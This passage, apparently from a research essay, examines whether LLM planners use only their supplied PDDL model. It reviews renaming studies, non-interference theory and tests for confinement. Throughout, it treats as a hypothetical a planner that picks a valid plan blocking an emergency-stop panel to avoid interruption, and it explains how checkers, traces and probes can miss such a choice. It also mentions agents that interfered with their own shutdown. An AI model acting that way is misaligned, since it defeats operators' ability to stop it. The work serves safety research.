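Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave the same 40 Blocksworld tasks to Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open language model, with a growing share of the names replaced by meaningless ones. It found valid plans for 27 tasks with the original names, 19 with half of them replaced and 16 with all of them replaced. Replacing the names did not change the length of the shortest solution to any task. The language model never declined to answer, but as more names were replaced, it produced more garbled actions and more actions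 whose preconditions did not hold.

Names chosen to mislead can lower a language model's success at planning much more than random names do. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that make other language models fail. They confirmed with a conventional solver that every renamed task still had a solution. In one set of tasks, described in ordinary prose, the model had to fetch a key and open a locked door. DeepSeek-R1 solved 83% of these tasks with the original names, 73% with random English words and 14% with the optimised names. The optimised names also cut the success rate of o4-mini, which was not used in the training, from 93% to 16%.

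Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek-R1 only to work out what the misleading names stood for. It recovered most of the meanings, and it planned well once its translations replaced the misleading names. The task description had contained the information it needed, but it did not use that information reliably while planning. Using a conventional solver for the search did not help much, because the language model still had to translate the task into a formal problem. DeepSeek-R1's success with that method on the key-and-door task fell from 98% to 3%.

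A system that learns need not depend on names. *GADAR* (2026) describes a planner trained on examples that converts each task into a graph before passing it to the learned part. The graph is the same whatever the names are, and the developers test this whenever they change the conversion. By contrast, in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 40,000 planning tasks and solutions from ten domains. The model found valid plans for 83% of new tasks from those domains, but for none from two domains that were not in its training data.

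The case for hints is therefore strong, but their importance varies widely. The worst-affected language models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier.

### When remembered rules replace the stated ones

A language model that has lost the hints in meaningful names and one that follows the wrong rules can both produce invalid plans, so success rates alone do not show which has happened. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) compared different kinds of replacement name in 35 games written in a formal language that, like PDDL, spells out every rule. They asked language models for the exact state of the game after five moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly 73% of the time with the original names, 64% with random strings and 52% with ordinary nouns such as "chair" and "forest". Random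 strings and nouns both remove the hints, so the extra 12 points lost with the nouns probably come from their everyday meanings interfering with the rules.

The same researchers found a clearer case in a game called Farmers. Its description is missing two rules about what happens to a player's other goods when the player buys or grows something. The game is still playable, and the written rules determine what happens, but the Gemini language models acted as if the missing rules were there. Gemini 2.5 Pro filled the gap during the task without mentioning it, though it pointed out the omission when the researchers asked whether the description contained mistakes. The crate files are also missing the panel, and a language model that fills gaps this way might supply it too.

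Other evidence comes from *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the rules are blocks of text that the player can push around. A rule may agree with common sense (walls stop the player) or contradict it (lava is safe). In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built 45 levels with rules of each kind. Gemini 3 Pro solved 62% of the common-sense levels and 13% of the contradictory ones. People who had watched a tutorial solved 96% and 82%, so the contradictory levels are somewhat harder, but that explains only part of Gemini's drop.

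Xu and colleagues also found that the form of the rules affects how closely a model follows them. They measured the probability a language model gave to the move that followed from the rules, minus the probability it gave to the move that common sense suggested. When the rules were in prose, the difference for Llama-3-70B was −0.18, so it favoured common sense, and more strongly than the 8-billion-parameter version did. When the rules were in code, the difference was +0.29, in favour of the rules. PDDL resembles code more than prose, so remembered rules may affect a model's answers less when it is given a PDDL file than when it is given a prose description of the warehouse.

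Training can also weaken the habit. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on about 600 examples, arranged in pairs with the same map but opposite rules. The model learned to write each level's rules as a program, which a classical search then used to find a solution. This system solved 93% of the common-sense levels and 76% of the contradictory ones. It did much better than Gemini 3 Pro, a far larger model.

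Newer language models still fall back on familiar rules, although the tests are less direct. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, described invented worlds with different laws of physics to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked them to work out the laws and use them to make predictions. In the hardest world, the models almost always predicted the right direction of change but often calculated its size with a relation from real physics. In *SciGame* (2026), models including GPT-6 Astra tried to discover scientific laws from experiments. On one set of tasks, their average success rate was 59% for real laws and 0% for altered ones. The models in both studies had to discover the laws, whereas a planner receives its rules in writing, so these failures may overstate the problem.

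Language models follow a single written statement much more reliably than the rules of a game or puzzle. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment in which, 96% of the time, they followed a fluent passage that contradicted their training. In its own tests, four of five language models followed the passage in at least 94% of cases. Those tests asked about isolated facts, whereas a planner has to apply many rules over many steps, and a single lapse can spoil the plan. This may be why the results on games and puzzles look so much worse. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, found that adding one sentence, such as a limit on the height of each stack of blocks, roughly halved the performance of four language models. The drop is consistent with the models relying on the familiar version of the task, but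 it could equally reflect the difficulty the extra rule adds.

On balance, remembered rules sometimes replace stated ones. The direct evidence comes mainly from games and is more limited than the evidence for hints.

### Considerations from outside the task

None of these experiments tests whether a language model chooses a plan because of something outside the task. They score a plan by whether it is valid, so two valid plans score the same whatever the reason for choosing one of them. The tasks also offer few outside reasons to prefer one plan, since the order in which blocks are stacked doesn't affect whether an AI system can be switched off. A high score on renamed tasks is therefore no evidence that a language model plans without such influences.

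Some language-model agents have interfered with their own shutdown while working on unrelated tasks, so researchers should take seriously the possibility that facts that ought to be irrelevant might affect which valid plan a language model picks. To test for this in a planner, they would have to record the language model's choice and see whether it changed with those facts.

Suppose the modeller, trying to be helpful, gives cell A a more descriptive name:

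```
(:objects dock cell-b crate1
          cell-a-in-front-of-emergency-stop)
```

To a classical planner, the label is only a longer string. The file still has no predicate for an emergency stop and no action that affects one, so little has changed by the standard of premise 2. But a language model reads the label as text and can combine it with what it has learned about emergency stops.

That could easily be an improvement. People have written a lot about keeping emergency stops clear, and a language model that has learned this advice may well choose cell B. But a language model with some tendency to avoid interruption could use the label to choose cell A. The modeller cannot tell from the files which will happen.

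### A language model that proposes and a program that checks

Developers often pair a language model with a checker. The language model proposes a plan, and the checker works through it in the supplied model, testing each action's precondition and then the goal. If any test fails, the checker rejects the plan and may report the fault so that the language model can try again. Only a valid plan reaches the robot. Debnath and colleagues mention a well-known version, LLM-Modulo, which surrounds a language model with formal verifiers.

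The checker accepts only plans that are valid in the supplied model, however unreliable the language model is. It also helps the language model recover from mistakes. In Obadinma and Zhu's Blocksworld tests with random English words as names, DeepSeek-R1 solved 56% of the tasks in one attempt and 80% with up to three attempts and feedback. If a task has no solution, the checker rejects every proposal, and the robot stays where it is. This matters because the systems that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested recognised fewer than 10% of unsolvable tasks.

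The checker does not decide which valid plan the robot carries out. Let q(π) be the probability that the language model proposes plan π on any one attempt. If it makes independent attempts until the checker accepts one, the probability that the robot carries out a valid plan π is

P(π) = q(π) / Σ q(π′),

where the sum runs over all valid plans π′. Suppose the language model proposes cell A 45% of the time, cell B 30% of the time and leaving the crate at the dock 25% of the time. The checker rejects the dock, so the final shares are 60% for cell A and 40% for cell B. The ratio between the two valid plans is 3 to 2 before and after checking. Whatever made the language model lean towards cell A passes through the checker intact.

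For the same reason, the checker catches some remembered rules but not others.

| What the language model brings to the crate task | Plan it proposes | Checker's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Docks usually have room for a crate | Leave the crate at the dock | Rejected |
| Nobody may put a crate in front of an emergency stop | Cell B | Accepted |
| A blocked emergency stop makes an interruption less likely | Cell A | Accepted |
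| Nothing beyond the files | Either cell | Accepted |

When a language model invents a permission, such as being allowed to leave the crate at the dock, its plan tends to be invalid. An invented prohibition or a preference for avoiding interruption leads it to a different valid plan. Nobody could distinguish the last three rows using only the checker's verdicts.

Training against a checker does not determine which cell the language model chooses either. Belcamino and colleagues gave their language model a reward of 1 for every valid plan that reached the goal. In the crate task, both cells would earn that reward. The training would steer the language model away from the dock but would not favor either cell, so any preference from earlier training could survive.

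### How much a free choice can carry

The original crate task has only two valid plans, so the choice between them can carry at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. In larger tasks, the choice can carry more. Suppose the robot has to park ten crates, one in each of ten bays, filling the bays in a fixed order. Each bay has two free cells, one of which is in front of a stop panel. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 valid plans, so the choice among them can carry log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, exactly enough to decide whether to block each of the ten panels.

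A planner that chose at random would block all ten panels about once in 1,024 runs. A language model that could read the labels and had the goal of blocking the panels could do it every time, and the checker would accept every plan. A language model that had learned the usual safety rules could instead keep all ten panels clear every time, which a confined planner could do only by chance.

Ten bits is an upper limit, and a much weaker influence could still do harm. Suppose the panel is equally likely to be next to either cell in a bay, and the language model picks the cell in front of it 80% of the time. Each choice then carries 1 − H(0.8) = 0.28 bits about the panel's position, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) measures the uncertainty in a choice with probability p. Ten choices carry only 2.8 bits, but the robot blocks eight of the ten panels on average, compared with five if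 the cells were chosen at random.

If the robot can take the bays in any order, there are 10! × 1,024 valid plans, or about 3.7 billion. The choice among them can carry almost 32 bits, and optional detours add more. Asking for an optimal plan narrows the choice if the plans score differently on the planning objective, but in the crate task both plans score the same. Developers can take the remaining choice away from the language model by having a separate program break ties by a fixed rule. Otherwise the language model decides which panels stay clear, even though every plan it produces is valid.

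## How to check that a planner uses only its supplied model

A valid plan looks the same whether a search program found it using only the files or a language model chose it because of something it knows about emergency stops, so checking plans is not enough to test premise 1. Computer security researchers have long studied how to show that one thing has no influence on another, so their work is a good place to start.

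### Confinement and non-interference

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The customer can keep the program away from other files, but it might still pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. The program could save the data in a file for its owner to collect. It could also encode the data in its bill, a copy of which goes to the owner, or in how heavily it loads the computer, which another program can measure. A leak usually leaves no evidence, unlike poor work, which shows up in wrong answers.

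"A Note on the Confinement Problem" describes how a service can leak a customer's data through the bill it sends. With a planner, the concern is that knowledge from outside the supplied model will get in. The planner's choice between valid plans still resembles the bill, because both are legitimate outputs that can depend on information they shouldn't.

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines non-interference as the absence of such an influence. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) restates this as a comparison between two runs of the system, one with any sequence of actions and the other with the first group's actions deleted from that sequence. The second group must see the same outputs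 in both runs.

For a planner, let e stand for everything except the supplied model M and the goal G, such as the panel's position, the time of day and the results of earlier runs. Non-interference then requires

F(M, G, e) = F(M, G, e′)

for every M, G, e and e′. The same model and goal must give the same plan, whatever else differs. The invariance proof derived this from premise 1, whereas here it is a condition to check.

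A single run cannot show whether the condition holds, because the condition compares runs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) also shows how a loose specification can hide a violation. In its example, a system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The system meets a requirement that its possible outputs not depend on the secret, because they are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. But an implementation could always output the secret and still fit this description. The instruction "return any valid plan" has the same weakness, because a planner that always blocks the panel also follows it.

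### Knowledge that never varies between runs

A language model that always picks the most probable next word can meet the condition and still use outside knowledge, because its parameters θ are the same in every run. If it has learned where stop panels usually are, comparing its runs will not reveal this.

Goguen and Meseguer excluded from their approach the related problem of inferring a forbidden fact from permitted ones. A language model does this if it uses the layout of the cells to work out where the panel probably is.

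A stricter condition also lets the parameters vary:

F_θ(M, G) = F_θ′(M, G),

where θ and θ′ belong to two language models that plan equally well but know different things about the world outside the files. This is closer to what premise 1 requires. It is hard to test, because training stores the ability to plan and the knowledge of warehouses in the same parameters, and developers have no clean way to replace one and keep the other.

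### Reading the program

A classical planner has no trained parameters, so a person can check premise 1 by reading its code and looking for anything besides the two files that could affect the plan, such as a network connection, a record of earlier runs or the clock. Some influences are easy to overlook. For example, the order in which a program goes through a set of states may depend on where they are stored in memory.

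Two of Lampson's rules apply directly to planners. A confined program must keep no information from one call to the next, and any program it calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. The second rule matters when a trained network guides the search, because someone reading the code can see that the planner loads the network's parameters but not what those parameters encode.

Reading can also support a proof. Rushby gives a version of Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem", which replaces the comparison of whole runs with three conditions on single steps. Applied to a planner, the theorem needs a definition of when two situations look alike to the program, for example when the files and the working memory are the same. The conditions are then:

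- In situations that look alike, the planner gives the same output.
- Situations that look alike still look alike after the same event.
- An event that should have no influence, such as an electrician moving the panel, leaves the situation looking as it did before.

If all three hold, no sequence of outside events can change the plan, by induction on the number of events. A planner that stops after examining a million states can pass, but one that stops after 60 seconds fails the third condition, because each tick of the clock changes something it consults.

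Another method is self-composition, which treats two copies of a program as one larger system. For a planner, both copies would receive the same files but run in different surroundings, and the proof would show that their plans always agree. This turns a comparison between runs into an ordinary property of the larger system. In *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, Lamport and Schneider (2021) extend the method to a larger class of conditions, including the security conditions they had seen.

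These are the strongest checks available for premise 1, but they have limits. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Goguen and Meseguer point out that a proof about a design does not show that the code follows the design. The files need a separate check, because even a perfectly confined search program can work from a file that contains a term like `ready` or one that a language model wrote.

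### A proof of agent confinement

Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, proves a kind of non-interference for systems that include language models. Each agent sees only its own part of the system's state. It can propose a change, but only a central program, the meta-agent, can make one. The meta-agent first checks that the new state would satisfy a set of declared rules called invariants. Suppose the budget is $100,000 and two agents propose to spend $45,000 and $60,000. Either proposal fits the budget alone, but together they exceed it, so the meta-agent accepts whichever it considers first and rejects the other.

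Sterling describes an agent as a function α(σ, ω). Here σ is the agent's slice, and ω, the "oracle trace", is a list of everything that arrives from outside computations. It includes random numbers, timestamps and every response from a language model. The first half of the proposition called Agent Confinement says that if two states give the agent the same slice, so that σ₁ = σ₂, then

α(σ₁, ω) = α(σ₂, ω).

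Sterling calls the proof immediate, since a function with the same inputs returns the same output. (The second half says that proposing an action does not itself change the state.)

In the crate task, the slice would be the two files, and the language model's reply, "cell A" or "cell B", would be an entry in ω. The proposition compares a warehouse where the panel is next to cell A with one where it is next to cell B, assuming the language model replies the same way in both. It guarantees that the agent doesn't look up the panel's position outside its slice of the state. But ω can be any sequence, so the proposition covers a language model that ignores emergency stops, one that keeps them clear and one that tries to block them, and can't be used to tell them apart.

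Restricting the agent's input is still useful. If the panel moved last night and the slice doesn't record it, the language model can't detect the move, although it may contain information about where such panels usually are.

Sterling's definition of the threat allows arbitrary proposals, including ones from a deliberately hostile agent. A different theorem protects against them by guaranteeing that if the starting state satisfies the invariants, every state the system reaches will too. An invariant that forbids crates in cell A would therefore keep the panel clear whatever the language model proposed. But somebody would have to know to write it, and Sterling excludes badly specified invariants from the guarantee. Without that invariant, the meta-agent would approve either cell.

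### Checking the plan

*VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes a widely used program for checking plans. *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* (Howey and Long, 2003) explains that such a program became possible because the third International Planning Competition had given PDDL2.1, a later version of PDDL, a precise meaning, so people agreed on what counts as a valid plan.

VAL can also report why a plan fails, which is sometimes informative. If a language model leaves the crate at the dock, VAL will report that `(free dock)` does not hold. If that failure recurs, it is reasonable to suspect that the language model is following a remembered rule about docks.

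Passing validation proves that a plan works in the supplied model, and checking a plan takes much less computation than finding one. But both crate plans pass, and a better validator would not help. Non-interference is a relation between runs, so a program that checks plans one at a time cannot test for it, however many plans it checks.

### A renaming test

Running a planner on altered files lets a tester compare its runs. Most of the renaming experiments on language models measured how many tasks the models solved, but a test of confinement has to record which valid plan the planner chose in each run.

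One design uses 300 warehouse tasks, each with two cells that are equally good according to the files. One cell's name mentions the emergency stop, such as `cell-by-emergency-stop`, and the other's is neutral, such as `cell-by-blue-shelf`. A second copy of each task swaps the two names everywhere in the files and changes nothing else. If names have no influence, the planner sends the crate to the same physical cell in both copies.

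The planner passes if this happens in all 300 tasks. A planner that changed cells in 1% of such tasks would have only a 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% chance of passing, so a pass is good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. That rate may still be too high for a large fleet. At 1%, robots that park 10,000 crates a day would put 100 of them in a different cell because of a name.

Many language models would probably fail for reasons unrelated to emergency stops. Belcamino and colleagues show how sensitive they can be to the form of the text. When they trained their small language model with meaningless names, its rate of valid plans in familiar domains fell from 83% to 71%. Keeping the original names but leaving step numbers and brackets out of the plans, a purely cosmetic change, lowered the rate almost as much, to 72%. In Blocksworld, meaningless names raised the rate from 90% to 100%, while the format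 change lowered it to 4%.

Belcamino and colleagues suggest that some of these effects may come from the tokeniser, which splits text into the pieces a language model processes. Their renaming also gave every task its own set of symbols. This removed familiar symbols along with their meanings, and the experiment could not separate the effects of the two changes. Swapping two names reduces both problems because the same strings appear in both copies.

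Two controls help to interpret a failure. Running the same file twice shows how often the plan changes by chance, and swapping two neutral names shows how often it changes because of wording in general. The test's neutral names should also come before the emergency-stop name alphabetically in half the tasks and after it in the rest. Otherwise, a classical planner that breaks ties alphabetically would seem to respond to the meaning of the emergency-stop name.

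The direction of the changes is also informative. Suppose the crate changes cells in 60 of the 300 tasks. In each of these, it goes either to the cell with the emergency-stop name both times or to the other cell both times. If emergency stops don't affect the choice, the split should be close to 30 and 30, and a split of 39 to 21 or more uneven would happen less than 5% of the time.

With that much random variation, 300 tasks have about an 80% chance of detecting a name that changes 9% of choices. Detecting one that changes 1% would take about 16,500 tasks. An even split therefore doesn't prove that the emergency stop has no effect on the language model's choices. A planner that changed cells 60 times has failed the strict test regardless of the split.

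A language model can pass while using outside knowledge, because it may recognise a task from its structure, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with four of the eight renamed domains. If it has learned that panels tend to be beside the cell nearer the dock, it can block that cell whatever the names. The crate then goes to the same place in both copies, and the language model passes.

To detect this, researchers would have to vary what the language model knows. They could adapt the method that Højmark and colleagues used to study beliefs about graders. One copy of the model would train on made-up documents saying that stop panels are beside the nearer cell, and the other on documents saying they are beside the farther one. If the copies then parked crates in different cells, knowledge from outside the files would be influencing the plan. This comes close to testing the stricter condition with θ and θ′,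 but only for one fact at a time, and the extra training might change other things too.

### Reading the reasoning and looking inside

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Corrêa and colleagues used these traces to learn which renamed domains Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised and how it planned. In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from scratch.

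A trace that mentions the emergency stop as a reason for choosing a cell is strong evidence of leakage, but the lack of any mention is much weaker evidence of confinement. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, filled in the missing rules of Farmers without mentioning in its trace that it had done so. Long traces are also hard to read, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its full allowance of 65,536 tokens on a renamed task.

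The renaming test could measure how much the traces leave out. Suppose swapping names makes a language model follow the emergency-stop label in 40 tasks, far more often than chance would explain, but only ten of the 40 traces mention the label. A person who relied on the traces would miss most of its influence.

Researchers can also examine a language model's internal activity. Karvonen's chess experiment suggests how this might work for planners. They would train a simple classifier to detect from this activity whether the language model is treating a cell as close to an emergency stop. They would then alter the activity and see whether the language model chooses a different cell. If it does, the language model can use this information to choose a plan, which a classifier alone could not establish.

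A positive result needs a control, such as the untrained network in the chess experiment. A negative result is harder to interpret because the language model might represent the emergency stop in a form the classifier missed, or in several unconnected places, as Byrnes feared about the off switch. Premise 1 excludes all outside knowledge, but researchers can search only for the concepts they think of. Inspection is therefore better at finding leakage than at ruling it out.

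### A plan that the files determine

Developers can avoid most of these difficulties by allowing only one correct answer. They could require the valid plan with the fewest actions and break ties by a fixed rule. For example, the rule could compare the plans' first steps and prefer the action listed earlier in the domain file or, if the actions are the same, the object listed earlier in the problem file. If the first steps match, the rule compares the second steps, and so on. The resulting plan, π*, depends only on M and G.

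Lampson proposed the same kind of solution for the bill. If the seller publishes its rules for charging, the customer can work out the correct amount, and the program has no freedom to encode anything in it. For a planner, anyone with the files can compute π* with their own program on their own computer and compare it with the plan the robot is about to carry out. Checking a single plan is now enough, because the planner may return only one. In the task with ten bays, this removes the ten bits that the choice among valid plans could carry.

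In the crate task, both plans take two actions, and `cell-a` comes before `cell-b` in the problem file, so π* uses cell A. The table shows how several systems would do on three of the checks.

| How the system chooses | Validator | Swapped names | Comparison with π* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the files and takes the first cell listed | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Leaves the crate at the dock, following a remembered rule | Fails | Passes | Fails |
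| Goes by a label that mentions the emergency stop | Passes | Fails | Fails if it picks cell B |
| Guesses from the layout where the panel is | Passes | Passes | Fails if it picks cell B |

A language model that picks cell A to block the panel still passes the comparison with π*. But the robot would have used cell A anyway, so the language model's reason didn't change the plan.

The language model can still decline to answer. If it declined whenever π* left a panel clear, robots would run only in warehouses where they blocked the panel. Developers can prevent this by having a classical planner take over after a set number of failed attempts.

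The main drawback is that optimal planning, which means finding a shortest plan, is hard. A program can check that a 20-step plan is valid by working through its steps, but to check that the plan is a shortest one, it has to rule out every shorter sequence of actions. With ten possible actions at every step, there are about 10¹⁹ of these. Good planners avoid examining most of them, but the work still grows quickly. Corrêa and colleagues call optimal planning fundamentally harder than finding any valid plan, and say that classical planners have a decisive advantage at it. They know of no method that guarantees an optimal plan when a language model writes the whole plan.

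This requirement would exclude Gemini's strategy for Blocksworld. Suppose ten blocks are stacked in one tower and the goal is to have the top block on the table and the other nine as they were. The shortest plan has two actions, picking up the top block and putting it down. Taking the whole tower apart and restacking the other nine blocks takes 34 actions. Both plans are valid, but only the shorter one could be π*.

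The requirement also removes much of the reason for using a language model. Developers who can compute π* to check an answer could send π* straight to the robot. The language model's plan might still save some work, because the search for π* can ignore any plan longer than it.

A simpler method avoids searching for the shortest plan and removes only the choices that are easy to recognise as interchangeable. In the ten-bay task, the files distinguish the two cells in each bay only by name. A separate program can take any valid plan, replace each chosen cell with the first one listed for that bay, and run the validator again. Every plan then uses the same ten cells. In more complicated tasks, the planner would still have some freedom to reorder actions and add unnecessary detours. Lampson likewise suggested limiting how much information a channel can carry when closing it would take too many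 resources.

The other drawback is that a fixed rule can repeat the same bad choice. In the crate task, it sends every crate to cell A and always blocks the panel. If panels tend to be next to the cell nearer the dock and the modeller lists that cell first, the rule blocks more panels than a random choice would. A language model that followed ordinary safety advice might have kept every panel clear, but the check would reject its plan.

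The rule also lets whoever writes the files, such as a language model, decide which cells the robot uses, by listing those cells first or, if the rule is alphabetical, by choosing their names. To prevent this, developers could base the order on something the writer doesn't control, such as each cell's coordinates on the floor plan. They could also roll dice once the files are final and publish the results. Anyone could still recompute the plan from the files and the published numbers, and each panel would have an even chance of staying clear.

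A plan that people can compute in advance is at least easy to inspect. Before the robot moves, operators can list every cell where it will put a crate and go check each one. In the crate task, they would only have to visit cell A to find the panel.

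## Why developers move to richer and learned models

Developers who want a planner that uses only its supplied model, and whose plans anyone can recompute, can build one with existing methods. Leading AI companies are nevertheless building systems that learn about the whole world from data. According to the competitive objection, this will continue, so confinement may work and still go largely unused. The objection has four steps:

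1. Hand-written models are expensive, and each covers a narrow range of tasks.
2. The most valuable tasks are open-ended, so nobody can list in advance everything they will involve.
3. Systems that know more about the world can do more of these tasks.
4. Developers who confine their planners will therefore lose customers to developers who don't.

### The cost of writing a model

ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, supports a team that wants to use AI to manage medicine supply chains. According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's web page about the funding programme, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its supply chains.

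Whether such work pays off depends on how often people reuse the model. Suppose a modeller charges $100 an hour and needs 40 hours to describe a type of warehouse in PDDL. The file costs $4,000, and a classical planner then solves each task for almost nothing. An open-ended agent needs no file but uses $5 of computing per task, so the file pays for itself after 800 tasks. A fleet that parks 1,000 crates a day would recover the cost on the first day, but somebody who needs to reschedule one conference would never recover the cost of a model.

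Even people who favour formal models doubt that humans can write enough of them by hand. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for ARIA's programme, called for teams of people to audit mathematical models of the world. But Dalrymple thought people could not hard-code the language for describing the world, and cited the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that the complexity of the outside world is endless. AI "copilots" would develop the models, with human experts supervising.

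Research on general-purpose agents has mostly gone further and let the system build its own model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) covers known dynamics in its first part, then turns to policies and models that agents learn from data.

### Work that nobody can describe in advance

Thornley (2025) argues in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that AI agents will need connections to the wider world, such as web browsers and robot limbs, to outperform people at their work. They will also need to be aware of that world, and so will inevitably recognise that people can shut them down. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, which doesn't depend on their being ignorant of shutdown. These agents would act as if they were certain they could not affect when a shutdown happens.

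Agents already do some long jobs without a supplied model. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 revision of ARIA's plan, Ammann cites the MirrorCode test, in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. Human engineers would have needed an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Ammann writes that AI agents can now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to produce in months. Software suits agents particularly well because they can run a program to see whether it works, so these figures don't show that agents do equally well at negotiation or management.

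*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an economic reason to expect developers to remove people from decision-making. By Amdahl's law, the slowest step in a process limits the gain from speeding up the others. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program takes to reach a decision, speeding up the program can at most double the speed of its decisions. The essay also describes "advanced chess", in which people played with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves, but later players picked from the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, players increasingly won by exploiting mistakes made by the human on the opposing side.

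The crate planner avoids this problem while it runs, because nobody has to approve each plan. But somebody has to write and update its files. If that takes 40 hours and the search takes ten seconds, a faster search saves almost no time.

The essay's other reason is that agents learn better because they can choose their own data. For example, a medical trial that may stop as soon as the results are clear can need far fewer patients than one of fixed size. An agent can also refrain from acting, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool that cannot act. A confined planner gives up this advantage, because if it ran experiments in the warehouse and revised its model to fit the results, the stop panel could influence its later plans.

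A richer model can slow a planner down, because considering possibilities takes time even when they turn out to be irrelevant. With ten possible actions at each of six steps, a planner has a million sequences to consider, and with three it has only 729. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea of considering fewer actions to robots that arrange objects on a table. A language model first selected the actions likely to work in the current situation, such as picking up a block within reach, then predicted only their results. This earned higher rewards than using the language model to predict everything.

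In a related test on stacking three blocks, mistakes about which actions would work made the search fail badly, even with a perfect simulator. Small models can therefore be better for planning if they leave out the right things. But the small model in the main experiments came from a language model with far more knowledge, so its success does not support confinement.

### A general agent contains a model of its environment

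An agent that is competent at a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of the world, so developers cannot avoid the issue by training such an agent without one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved this in *General agents contain world models* by showing that anyone who can give the agent goals and observe its choices can reconstruct how its environment responds to its actions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour could arise without a model, because the world is its own best model.

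The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its probabilities do not change over time.
- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The agent observes the full state and does not choose at random.
- The agent can pursue any goal made of up to n subgoals in a row. Its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

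The number n is the depth of the goals, and δ is the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent. A goal can also offer a choice between two sequences, and this choice makes the reconstruction possible.

Suppose operators always restart the warehouse robot after a stop, and a researcher wants to learn from the robot's choices how often parking in cell B leads to a stop. The researcher gives the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left and then park in cell B 100 times with at most k stops, or turn right and then park there 100 times with more than k stops. The turn does nothing except commit the robot to one of these options.

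If the true rate is 10%, the chance of more than nine stops is 55%, so the best choice for k = 9 is to turn right. The chance of more than ten stops is 42%, so the best choice for k = 10 is to turn left. The researcher sees the robot switch at k = 10 and estimates the rate at 10 in 100.

Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another, and P̂ the estimate. The theorem guarantees that

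|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

| True probability | Depth of goals (n) | Failure rate (δ) | Maximum error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 101 | 10% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 10,001 | 10% | 0.45 |
| 10% | 901 | 90% | 4.5 |
| 0.1% | 101 | 10% | 0.47 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must still contain an accurate model if it does so for deep enough goals. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. It recovered a good model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

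*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version that requires only good average performance and allows random choices. The proof treats each choice as a bet. Suppose one option succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%. An agent that picks the worse option in 10% of cases succeeds 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, which is 7.5% below the best possible rate of 80%. An agent that falls short by less than this must pick the worse option less often, so something inside it must reflect which option is better.

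*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the original theorem to agents that choose at random and cannot see the full state, provided that δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that flipped a coin between the two options would always achieve at least half the best success rate, even though its choices would reveal nothing.

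### What a capable agent can still lack

The theorem has several exceptions that matter for an off switch. One is agents that pursue only goals they can achieve in the next step. Richens and colleagues constructed such an agent that chooses perfectly whatever the probability in question is, so nobody can learn the probability from its choices. But few useful planners are limited to such goals, since even parking a crate takes two steps.

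Rare events are a more important exception. In the last row of the table, the possible error is almost five times the true probability. An agent could meet the theorem's standard and still treat a stop that happens once in a thousand runs as impossible. The theorem does not cover permanent shutdown at all, because a robot that is off for good cannot reach any other state.

Cifuentes adds that an agent whose goals refer only to what it observes can succeed without knowing the underlying world. The extended proof also gives the agent unlimited time, and the result might not hold if delay carried a penalty.

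The most useful limit for confinement, which Nayebi states, is that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between things its goals never test. If all the goals concern crates and cells, and people never affect the results, an agent can achieve every goal without any information about people.

In the real warehouse, people affect the results because runs through cell B fail more often when they press the panel. An agent that could competently carry out long sequences of parking tasks there would have to account for the higher failure rate, but it would not have to represent panels or operators. Developers could therefore leave people out of the agent's model, but the model would still reflect their effect on its work, which is enough to favour blocking the panel.

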